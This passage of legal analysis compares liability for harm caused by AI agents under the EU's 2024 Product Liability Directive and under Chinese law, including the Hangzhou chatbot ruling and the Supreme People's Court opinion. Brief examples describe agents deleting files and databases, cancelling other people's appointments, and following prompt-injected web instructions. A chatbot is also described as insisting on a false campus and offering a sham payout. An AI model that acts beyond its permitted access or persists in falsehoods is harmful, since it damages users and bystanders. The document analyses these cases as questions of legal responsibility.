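*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer took all reasonable care. In an American court, a person hurt by an AI agent may first have to argue that software is a product.

Each member state must write the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) into its own law. Article 3 bars member states from giving injured people more or less protection than the directive does, apart from a few exceptions it allows. The articles are binding, and the 64 recitals that precede them explain what the legislators meant, which helps courts interpret the articles. The deadline for national laws is 9 December 2026, so no court has yet applied the new rules to an agent, and lawyers can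 only predict their effect from the text.

### Old and new agents

The directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 (Article 2). The published text originally read "after 9 December". The 1985 directive applies only to products supplied before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered an agent launched on 9 December. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) classes the original date as an obvious error in all language versions.

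Which directive applies depends on when a company first supplies the product in the EU in the course of business, whether or not it charges for it. An agent that went on sale in Europe in the summer of 2026 therefore stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures somebody in 2028. This is worse for the injured person because the old directive does not mention software, and the EU acknowledges in recital 3 of the new one that the meaning of "product" had become uncertain.

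Agents change often, however, and an update can move one from the old rules to the new. Under recital 40, a product that changes substantially through an update, or through an AI system's continuous learning, counts as newly supplied at the time of the change. Article 4 refers first to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change the hazard, create a new one or increase the risk. If a company launched an assistant in October 2026 that could only draft emails, and an update the following January let it send them and make payments, the updated assistant would probably count as a new product, whereas a security patch would not have that effect.

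Replacing the model inside an agent is harder to classify. A stronger model changes what the agent can do, but the manufacturer may have planned for continued model upgrades in its first risk assessment. It is also unclear whether someone who subscribes in 2027 to an unchanged service from 2026 receives a new product or the old one.

### Software, advice and horseradish

Article 4 lists software as a product, along with electricity and raw materials. Under recital 13, this applies whether the customer stores the software on a device, reaches it through the cloud or subscribes to it as a service. A model that a developer offers only through an interface is therefore a product, and its developer is a manufacturer.

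Information is not a product under the Directive, and Recital 13 gives media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. The exclusion is in line with a case about the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung*. reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ* recounts that a columnist known as a "herbal priest" recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, and the paper told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader removed the poultice after three hours because of a severe skin reaction and claimed €4,400 in damages, according to Courthouse News.

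The Austrian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the newspaper was a defective product. *Judgment in Case C-65/20* (2021), usually called *KRONE*, held that it was not. The judges treated the advice as a service unrelated to the printed paper carrying it, and the directive covers only products. The reader could still try other kinds of claim, such as one based on the publisher's carelessness.

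A chatbot that recommended three hours of horseradish would be a harder case. Its developer would cite *KRONE* and the exclusion of information. The injured person could reply that the newspaper was not defective as an object, whereas a chatbot generates its wrong answer by running, and recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The injured person's argument seems stronger, but a court might hesitate to accept it because it would make the exclusion very narrow for AI systems. Judge Conway faced a similar difficulty in *Garcia* when she separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. The problem mostly does not arise with agents, because actions such as cancelling an appointment are not advice.

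It is less clear whether add-on skills are products. Some contain code, but others are just written instructions that an agent follows, and a developer could argue that these are no more a product than a recipe in a newspaper. However, recital 16 treats a digital file that controls a 3D printer as a product, and a written skill controls an agent in much the same way. The comparison with printer files is imperfect because Article 4 limits such files to those used to make physical objects.

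### Free software and the companies that build on it

Article 2 exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. According to recital 14, neither contributing to such software nor posting it non-commercially in an open repository counts as putting it on the market. Supply by a non-profit organisation is normally exempt too. The exemption ends when a supplier charges for the software or takes users' personal data for purposes other than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

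OpenClaw would probably qualify for the open-source exemption, since its publisher is a non-profit foundation that charges nothing for it. The foundation's paid developers and corporate donors could be cited as evidence of commercial activity, but neither the directive's articles nor its recitals treat donations as a sign of it. A company that publishes a model for download to attract customers to its paid version has a weaker case, since the directive applies to commercial supply even when it is free. There is also some doubt about whether a model's weights count as openly shared source code if the developer does not release its training data and methods.

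A business that builds exempt software into its own product can be liable for flaws in that software. Suppose a German company sells a household assistant based on OpenClaw, and a flaw in OpenClaw makes the assistant switch off a customer's heating in January, making her ill. Under recital 15, the company is liable for the flaw as if it had written the code, and OpenClaw's maintainers are not liable to the customer. The company would also have trouble recovering the compensation from the maintainers, because Article 14 provides for claims only against other businesses that are liable under the directive.

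This is close to the majority view among American commentators, which Choi criticises as impractical. The European rule requires vendors to pay when a defect injures someone, but does not require them to inspect open-source code. That gives vendors good reason to test the code they depend on or to pay its maintainers. The rule leaves a gap when people download free software themselves. If a hobbyist installs OpenClaw from its repository, there may be no liable framework company, and an injured person would have to find a defect in the model or in something else that a business supplied.

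### What makes an agent defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. European courts do not have to classify the defect as one of manufacturing, design or warning. The standard is what the public at large may expect (recital 30), so the beliefs of one very trusting or very expert user do not matter. An injured person may point to a safer design, as Martinez did with the tire, but the directive does not require her to.

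When deciding whether a product is defective, Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions and labelling. A missing instruction can therefore make a product defective, for example if a company sells an agent that is reasonably safe in a sandbox but never tells its customers to turn the sandbox on. The injured person does not have to prove that the company knew about the danger.

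Under recital 31, however, even a good warning cannot make "an otherwise defective product safe", and a company does not escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar view of Goodrich's label. Reasonably foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes by a machine operator who loses concentration. A user who approves the fortieth request in an hour without reading it seems comparable, so a framework company could not assume that its approval prompts would always work.

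Other circumstances on the list matter particularly for agents:

- **Learning.** Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody programmed the agent to cancel the appointment.
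- **Other products.** Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of things that people use together with the product, such as websites, skills and other companies' models.
- **Cybersecurity.** A security hole can be a defect in itself. This would matter for an agent that follows hidden instructions in a web page, or whose default settings let strangers connect to it.
- **Intended users.** An agent for retirees has to meet retirees' needs.

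Safety is normally judged as of the day the product went on sale. But a manufacturer that can still send updates, itself or through another company, as software makers usually can, keeps the product under its control, and under Article 7 safety is then judged as of the day that control ends. Article 11 also denies the manufacturer the defence that a defect appeared only after the sale if the cause was an update, a connected service or the lack of an update necessary for safety. The directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a company that leaves a known vulnerability unpatched is liable for the resulting harm. If the company offers the patch and the owner does not install it, the company is not liable for the lack of an update.

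Some American states require a warning after the sale, while the European rules put more pressure on the manufacturer to repair the product. Under Article 7, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so OpenClaw's maintainers could block access from outside addresses without conceding that the earlier version was defective.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect was undiscoverable, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it supplied the product or while it still controlled it (Article 11). The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer itself knew. California's jury instruction uses a similar idea, but requires the injured person to prove that the risk was knowable.

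Prompt injection could hardly pass this test, because OpenClaw's maintainers have said publicly that it is unsolved. The defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered, so it does not protect a manufacturer that knew of a defect but could not fix it. A manufacturer would do better to argue that the public is not entitled to expect complete resistance to an attack that no company can prevent. The claimant would reply that the public may at least expect the agent not to have unlimited access to a bank account in the meantime. Member states may also abolish the defence for particular kinds of product, or keep older laws that do so (Article 18).

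### Can a company rely on someone else to give the warning?

The directive contains no equivalent of the learned intermediary rule. A European court would ask whether the product was as safe as the public could expect, regardless of who had received a warning. Article 13 also prevents a company from reducing its liability on the ground that a third party's act or omission contributed to the harm. If an IT department ignored a framework's documentation and an agent then injured an employee, the framework's developer could not use the department's failure to reduce its own liability.

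Part of the idea may survive in the definition of a defect, since Article 7 covers both the instructions and the product's intended users. A company that sells a diagnostic agent only to hospitals, trains their staff and requires a clinician to review each result could argue that people expect such a product to be safe in trained hands, as they do with surgical instruments. The argument would fail if the company could foresee that hospitals would skip the review. That is similar to the principle of reasonable reliance in *MacDonald*. But a European company would be arguing that its product was not defective, and proving that it had warned somebody would not help if the product was still unsafe.

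Article 5 gives a claim to any individual who suffers damage, including bystanders, so the clinic patient would not need to show that anyone should have warned her.

### Model developers and framework companies

Under Article 4, a company that assembles an agent is its manufacturer, and so is a company that sells someone else's agent under its own name or trademark. The manufacturer is liable for the whole agent, including any defective part it built in or approved.

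A model developer is the manufacturer of its model. It is usually also a component maker, because components include intangible items and online services on which a product depends. Article 8 makes a component maker liable if three conditions hold:

1. The component was defective.
2. It became part of the product with the product manufacturer's involvement or consent.
3. It made the product defective.

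The injured person does not need to show that the developer helped to design the agent. The developer has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or the agent maker's instructions (Article 11). It could use this defence if the framework company had told it to supply a version of the model with fewer safeguards. The defence would be weak if the same model overrode other people's bookings in every framework.

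Users often choose the model themselves, as they do with OpenClaw. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making a connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The manufacturer of a commercial framework that worked like OpenClaw would therefore not be liable for a defective model that a user picked from a list. The model's developer would still be liable for the model as a product in its own right (recital 36). The framework itself might also be defective if it let any model, however unreliable, delete files without approval.

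The result is different if the manufacturer presents the component as part of its product. Recital 50 gives the example of a television that a company advertises as including a video application. The company remains liable for defects in the application even if viewers must download it from someone else's website. A framework company that advertised hundreds of "built-in" skills would be in a similar position, even if outside authors had written them.

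### Businesses that modify or use an agent

A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is treated as a manufacturer (Article 8). This could apply to a company that downloads a model and retrains it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company would not be liable if it proved that the defect lay in a part it had not changed.

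A modification is within the original manufacturer's control if it "authorises or consents to" the change. Developers who publish models commercially usually invite modification in their licences, so an injured person could argue that the developer had consented to every later change and was liable for all of them. The developer would answer that general permission to experiment is not approval of a particular change. A court would probably prefer the developer's reading, since the other would leave the modifier with little responsibility, but the wording allows either.

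A business that merely installs and uses a finished agent is neither a manufacturer nor a distributor. If a clinic's own deployer gave an agent far too much access, the patient would have to sue the clinic under national rules on fault, without any of the help the directive gives claimants.

The directive can apply to companies that use agents they built themselves. Article 4 counts those who develop a product "for their own use" as manufacturers, and a product can come under the directive through its first use in the EU in the course of business, without any sale. OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face without a sale, and the lack of one is a serious obstacle to an American product claim. If a developer ran a similar test in Europe and the agents injured someone, that person could argue that the test itself had put the agents into service. This argument is new, and a developer would reply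 that testing a prototype is not using it. The examples in recital 26 are lifts, machinery and medical devices. It is also uncertain whether an agent on American servers that breaks into a European computer is being used in the EU.

### Cloud hosts, importers and online platforms

The directive has no separate category for cloud hosts, so their liability depends on what they do. A host that only rents out servers provides a service, and the directive does not apply to services as such. A host that sells an agent under its own brand, as Tencent and Baidu did in China, or builds one into a larger product would be a manufacturer in Europe. A host that offers another company's commercial agent under that company's name is a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible business in the EU, asks the distributor for one, and is not given the name of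 either such a business or the distributor's own supplier within a month.

It is unclear whether the exemption for free software covers a host that offers one-click installation. The host could argue that OpenClaw stays exempt because its developers wrote it outside any business. The exemption covers software "developed or supplied" outside commercial activity, and the word "or" supports this reading. The injured person could answer that the host supplied OpenClaw in the course of business, to sell server time, and that free commercial supply still counts. Recital 14 states that the directive should apply where someone supplies free software for a price, and recital 15 makes a business liable for defects in free software that it builds into its product. The more a host adds, such as a default model, its own settings and a monthly subscription, the harder it becomes to claim that it only passed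 OpenClaw on.

Many agents come from the United States or China, and an injured person may struggle to enforce a judgment there. Article 8 therefore extends liability to the importer who brings the product onto the EU market and to any representative the manufacturer has formally appointed in the EU. If there is neither, the injured person can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a business that performs at least two of the tasks of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching goods for others.

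These rules work better for physical goods than for downloads. A European shop that imported Longgang's "lobster boxes", storage devices with a preinstalled agent, would be liable like the manufacturer. But when a European customer subscribes directly on a Californian company's website, there may be no importer, and there is no company that packs or ships the product. The customer still has a claim against the Californian company, but perhaps not against anyone in the EU. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot collect damages.

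An online platform, such as an app store, can be liable like a distributor if it lets consumers buy from traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think it came from the platform or from a trader under its control. Even then, it is liable only if it fails to name a responsible business within a month. Under the Californian decisions against Amazon, an injured customer could sue the platform at once, even if she could identify another business to sue. A marketplace of free skills by hobbyists would probably fall outside the European rule, because the hobbyists may not be traders.

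### Sharing the bill

If several businesses are liable for the same injury, Article 12 lets the injured person collect the whole award from any one of them. The business that pays can then claim from the others under national law. Wrongdoing by an outsider does not reduce the award, so a manufacturer whose vulnerable agent followed an attacker's hidden instructions still owes the full amount. The award can be reduced if the injured person was also at fault, for example if she neglected to install a security update that would have prevented the harm.

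Neither a contract nor a national law that caps the amount can take these rights away (Article 15), so the cap in Cursor's terms would not limit what an injured European could recover. Article 15 protects only the injured person, however. If a framework company had paid the clinic patient in full, its contract with the model developer might limit what it could recover from the developer, provided national law upheld the limit.

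A small firm that supplies software for a larger product can agree with the product's manufacturer that the manufacturer will not reclaim from it any compensation paid to an injured person. The EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than fifty staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly. The firm must also negotiate the waiver, and a skill's author with two employees may have little influence over a large framework company's contract.

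An injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable business. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product was first supplied, or twenty-five if an injury was slow to appear.

### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim, and only for the kinds of damage listed in Article 6: death, injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Compensation covers all financial losses resulting from such damage, and pain and suffering if national law allows.

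The Directive covers the loss of data, which settles a question that has divided American courts. It covers property unless the owner uses it exclusively for work, but it excludes data that the owner uses even partly for work, because the legislators feared too many lawsuits (recital 22). There is also usually no loss if a free backup exists.

| What the agent did | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
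| Cancelled an appointment, so that a patient's illness became worse | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deleted family photographs that had no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| Ruined a laptop that its owner used for both work and leisure | Yes |
| Deleted an inbox that its owner used for both work and private mail | No |
| Deleted PocketOS's database | No, because a company owned it and used it for business |
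| Leaked private messages | Not by itself, but data protection law may help |
| Ran up a large bill for model use | No, because the loss is purely financial |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), written for French-speaking businesses, makes the same distinction. It contrasts the liability of a company that sells an agent under its own brand with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would make the seller pay for injuries to people but not for lost money. This is a large omission, because disastrous payments by agents are among the dangers people worry about most. Consumers would need to rely on contract law, payment rules or proof of fault to recover lost money.

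### Disclosure and presumptions

Article 10 of the Directive requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but eases that burden in two ways.

The first is access to evidence. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate (Article 9). The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records (recital 42). The court can require it to present technical material in an understandable form, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document. The clinic patient could ask a model developer for test results that showed the model overriding other people's bookings.

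But disclosure applies only between the parties to the case. Recital 43 leaves evidence held by third parties to national law. In the clinic case, the most useful record is probably the agent's log. The deployer may hold that log, but it is not liable under the directive unless it built or modified the agent. Article 9 also does not help a victim who does not know whose agent harmed her, because she has no defendant yet.

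The other kind of help is a set of presumptions. A court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm. Recital 46 includes products that do not keep the logs the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes.

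If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume the causal link. Finally, the court must presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove them and the injured person shows that each is likely. Under Recital 48, which mentions machine learning, the injured person does not have to explain how an AI system works or why that makes the case difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

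Cancelling a stranger's appointment might not count as an obvious malfunction, because the agent did get its user the early appointment he had asked for. The patient whose appointment was cancelled would do better to rely on the rule on excessive difficulty. She would also do better to base her claim on the missing approval step than on a missing warning, because she would still have to show that the deployer would probably have acted on a warning, and the directive has no express presumption that people heed warnings.

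### National laws in December 2026

Germany will meet the directive's deadline. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) sets out the government's bill, which rewrites a statute from 1989. The Bundestag passed the bill in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that the law applies from 9 December and covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, with the same exemption for non-commercial open-source software. Nicolas expects its practical effect on faulty apps to become clear only with the first court decisions.

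Austria is late in implementing the directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that public consultation on a draft had closed on 12 November but parliament had not yet received a government bill. The new rules would end the current requirement that people bear the first €500 of damage a product does to their property. Januschewsky, who is about to release a first app built with an AI coding tool, thinks the change matters more to small software firms than the EU's AI Act does.

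If Austria transposes the directive late, an injured person there could not enforce it directly against a private company, because a directive binds states. Her court would have to interpret the existing Austrian statute as closely to the directive as its wording allowed. Whether she could claim against the state instead is a separate question.

German businesses objected most to the disclosure rules. In the DIHK's *Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), the chambers of commerce argued that these rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to produce elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. They also wanted safeguards for trade secrets. In a later statement to the Bundestag, the DIHK complained that the bill's broad evidence rules went beyond what the directive requires.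 German insurers disagreed, and the GDV's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* welcomes the bill because it adds nothing to EU law.

Article 9 requires every member state to provide for disclosure once a claim is plausible, so the DIHK's complaint can only be about details. National legislators have some choice over how specific a request must be. The fear of fishing expeditions has some basis, but without disclosure the clinic patient would have to prove a defect in a system whose records only the defendants could read.

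Other objections concerned companies that supply or alter parts. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents Germany's states, pointed to the cost for manufacturers, especially those that make components. The digital industry association Bitkom, in *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), criticised the draft's word for a manufacturer's agreement to a modification, *Einverständnis*, because it is not a legal term, and asked for the directive's own wording. The wording matters because that agreement can determine whether the original developer or the business that retrained its model has to pay.

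### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue on the basis of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Consumer groups thought this too weak, and BEUC, their European umbrella organisation, objected that people harmed by AI services would still have to prove that the operator was at fault. Industry groups thought the revised product rules were enough. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

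The withdrawal matters most where the Product Liability Directive does not apply. Claimants there depend on contract or on national fault rules, which differ from country to country. They include a company whose database an agent deletes, a consumer who loses money to a mistaken payment and a patient who sues a careless deployer. The withdrawn proposal would not have let any of them claim under strict liability, but it might have helped some of them obtain the agent's logs.

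Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, links the revival of this argument in 2026 to harm that agents have caused, including during testing and before commercial release. She interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies involved. Parliament is divided, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that even the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree. A Green member dismissed the claim that liability would hold back innovation: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

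## Chinese courts and rules: the Hangzhou ruling and the Supreme People's Court's opinion

The European Union treats software as a product by statute. China has no general AI statute, and in 2025 a Hangzhou court classified a chatbot as a service. The operator was therefore liable only if it had been negligent, and the warnings on its screens helped it win.

### Two routes in the Civil Code

Chinese courts decide such cases mainly under the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021. Under its ordinary rule, Article 1165, anyone who through fault harms another person's civil rights or interests must compensate that person for the damage. The injured person normally has to prove fault, but in some fields a statute presumes it unless the defendant disproves it. Article 1166 allows liability without fault only where a statute provides for it.

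Product liability is one of those exceptions, and Articles 1202 to 1207 set it out:

- **Liability (1202).** A producer pays if a defect in its product harms someone, even if it was not careless.
- **Choice of defendant (1203 and 1204).** The injured person can claim from either the producer or the seller. Whichever of them pays can recover the money from the party that was responsible for the defect, such as a transport company.
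- **Prevention (1205).** Anyone whom a defect endangers can demand that the producer or seller remove the danger, without waiting for an accident.
- **Duties after sale (1206).** Producers and sellers who discover a defect later must promptly take measures such as stopping sales, warning users and recalling the product. If they act too late or do too little, they also pay for the additional harm.
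- **Punitive damages (1207).** These are available if someone dies or suffers serious injury because a company knowingly made or sold a defective product, or failed to take effective measures after the sale.

The Product Quality Law defines a product as something processed or manufactured for sale, so free software does not fit the definition well. A defect is an unreasonable danger to people or other property, and an inadequate warning can be a defect. A product that breaches a national or industry safety standard is also defective. As in Europe, a producer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time of supply could not have revealed the defect.

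Chinese statutes also impose duties to warn directly:

| Statute | Who must warn | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|
| Product Quality Law | Producers | Products that may endanger people or property if someone uses them wrongly; the warning must be a sign or a statement in Chinese |
| Consumer Protection Law, at the time of supply | Businesses that supply consumers with goods or services | Dangers to people or property, the correct way to use the product or service, and how to prevent harm |
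| Consumer Protection Law, after supply | Businesses that discover a dangerous defect in goods or services | Telling the authorities and consumers immediately, and taking measures such as a recall or stopping the service |
| Civil Code, Article 1206 | Producers and sellers | Defects that they discover after the product has gone into circulation |

The Consumer Protection Law matters most for agents because it covers services, so a company still owes consumers a clear warning even if it persuades a court that its agent is a service. Under regulations that took effect in 2024, a business must also keep consumers safe when it gives goods or services away, so Tencent could not excuse a missing warning by saying that its engineers had installed OpenClaw for free. But the law protects only a company's own consumers. The clinic patient bought nothing from any of the companies, so the patient would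 have to rely on the Civil Code.

### A chatbot's false campus and its "promise"

In March 2025 a man identified in reports only as Liang accepted the user agreement of a general-purpose chatbot app. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. Liang corrected it, but the app kept saying that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, according to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), an article in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报. When he supplied admissions information from the university's website, the app said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes.

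Liang sued the operator there for 9,999 yuan. He argued that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and spend money checking the facts, and that the promise of compensation was binding. The company replied that a model's output is not a statement of the company's intentions, that it had taken reasonable care and that Liang had lost nothing.

The court first held that the chatbot's promise did not bind its operator. An AI system has no legal personality in China, so it cannot make a binding declaration or act as a company's representative or messenger. The operator had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer, and nothing it had done suggested that it would honour whatever the model generated. Liang also could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions another user, a security guard whose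 poems an AI system offered to sign for 100,000 yuan.

This reasoning would protect a shop less if it used an agent to negotiate prices, because the shop would be using the agent to communicate its offers and customers would have good reason to rely on them.

### Why the court called the chatbot a service

The court took the word "service" from China's 2023 rules on generative AI and gave four reasons for not applying product liability:

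1. A general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and no workable quality standard against which anyone could inspect it.
2. Information is not normally highly dangerous in itself.
3. The provider cannot adequately foresee or control what the model will generate.
4. Liability without fault could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

Liang therefore had to prove fault. He claimed only financial losses, so the court could not treat the harm itself as a sign that the company had acted unlawfully, as it might have done if the chatbot had damaged his reputation or property. The company would be liable only if it had breached a duty of care, and the court described three such duties.

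A provider must strictly screen out harmful material that the law prohibits. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case, explains that the provider is at fault as soon as such material appears.

A provider must tell users that its output may be inaccurate and put that notice where they will see it. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI“Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that professional questions involving personal or property safety call for a direct warning at the right time and place.

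**Reliability.** A provider must use the technical measures that are standard in its industry, but it does not have to guarantee accurate answers. The duty is stricter for services in fields such as healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

The operator had placed notices on the app's welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. The court found that these steps were reasonable care. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decision. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed.

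A general notice was enough for a question about a university, where Liang could check the answer on the university's website. The duty to warn at the right moment would be much more demanding for an agent. An agent cancelling a patient's appointment would have to warn the patient just before the cancellation, and a notice on the welcome page would probably come too early. The warning would protect the patient only if the agent stopped and waited for an answer. An approval step, which American plaintiffs would present as a safer design, could therefore become part of the Chinese duty to warn.

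The court's advice to the public also suits chatbots better than agents. Judge Xiao, who heads its cross-border trade division, wrote that people should treat generative AI as a tool for drafting and looking things up, and never let it replace their own decisions. But people install an agent so it can make some decisions for them. A company that advertises an agent for that purpose could hardly blame users for not checking every step.

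The ruling is influential, but it comes from a court of first instance and does not bind other courts. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, who wrote before the full judgment was public, thought the ruling left open what care a provider owes when false output leads to mental harm or death. Chinese courts have not always sided with providers. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报, mentions another case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal accusations.

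### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the *Opinions of the Supreme People's Court on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law* (最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见, document 法发〔2026〕10号). The opinion has 24 articles and took effect the same day. Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the opinion is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, but it sets out how courts nationwide should apply existing statutes, and lower courts will probably follow it.

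Article 3, which the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) reproduces, makes fault the rule for harm involving AI unless a statute provides otherwise. To decide whether someone was at fault, and how seriously, judges must consider:

- the setting, the system's degree of autonomy, and how transparent its technology and information are;
- the potential risks and how far they extend;
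- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

The article does not specify whether more autonomy should count for or against a provider. The better argument is that a provider should take more care when its agent is more autonomous. The user of an agent that works for hours without asking can foresee and control very little, so safety depends mostly on what the developer and the framework company built in, and they also chose how often the agent would ask. The opinion takes a similar approach to copyright, where liability should match a party's control and duty of care, as Liu Yan (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. A provider might still argue that it has less control over a highly autonomous agent, a point that helped the chatbot's operator in Hangzhou.

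Article 7 covers generated content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. The provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it does not take timely steps such as stopping the output. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. A user who maliciously prompts a system to generate such content is also liable. Article 7 could help a person whom an agent repeatedly defames in messages, but not the clinic patient, because a cancelled appointment is not defamatory and a notice would come too late.

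Despite the rule on notices, a provider cannot always wait for one before acting. The court's judicial committee told the drafters that companies cannot take the profits without the responsibility, and that courts may still hold a provider liable if it ignored an obvious violation.

### The stricter rule for robots and vehicles

The opinion is stricter about AI in physical form. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, explains in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) that products such as self-driving cars come under product liability because they directly affect the safety of people and property. Product liability would presumably cover a household robot too. Judges consider such a product's nature and purpose, its ability to learn and how much control the user has when deciding whether it is defective. Generative AI, by contrast, mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone.

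The opinion is most specific about cars. If a defect in a vehicle causes an accident, the victim can sue the manufacturer or seller. Most current cases involve assisted driving, where a human driver must stay alert. If a defect and the driver's carelessness together cause the harm, the victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller, according to CCTV News's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026), which cites Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Under that article, each party pays in proportion to its responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine the proportions. Unlike a claimant under the European directive, the victim could therefore lose part of the award if the driver could not pay.

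Two other rules for cars would be useful for agents. First, a court can order manufacturers, sellers and operators to supply true and complete driving records, as Liu Xi (2026) explains in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*. This addresses the complaint that a driving system may switch itself off a second before a crash, leaving the driver formally in control. An injured person might similarly want an agent's log to show whether the user had any real chance to intervene. Second, consumers can sue companies that mislead them about how automated a car is. A company that advertised an agent as fully autonomous but told users in the small print to supervise it would face a comparable complaint under general consumer law.

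In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026), Fang Jianzhong, a law professor in Hangzhou, welcomed the opinion but thought it still gave judges too little practical guidance on finding fault and on when to exempt open-source or closed models from liability.

### Is an agent a product?

An agent does not fit neatly on either side of the court's line, because it is software like a chatbot but acts as a car does. Sun's reason for stricter liability for AI in physical form is that it directly affects people and property. That reason also applies to an agent that deletes files, even though the agent has no physical form.

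The distinction could produce odd results. Someone knocked over by a robot running OpenClaw could claim under product liability, but she would probably have to prove fault if the same agent cancelled her clinic appointment. Longgang's "lobster box", which comes with an agent preinstalled, is harder to classify. A box that caught fire would clearly be a defective product, but if its agent wiped the owner's files, the seller would argue that only the service had failed.

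Chinese scholars disagree about product liability even for chatbots, a question Cheng calls highly controversial. Judge Xiao rejects the view that providers should be liable without fault, arguing that each output is a unique response to an open-ended instruction and that heavy liability could discourage innovation. Cheng supports the court's approach. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, also favours fault-based liability, combined with disclosure and evidence rules that would make it easier for victims to prove their cases.

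The Hangzhou court's four reasons are less convincing for agents. An agent that manages bookings has a specific use, and an inspector can test whether it asks before it cancels something. Its output may be a command rather than information, and commands can be dangerous. The framework company cannot predict every response from the model, but it can write ordinary code that blocks a deletion until a person approves. The concern about burdening the industry remains, but it applies to any strict rule, and the Supreme People's Court accepted that burden for cars.

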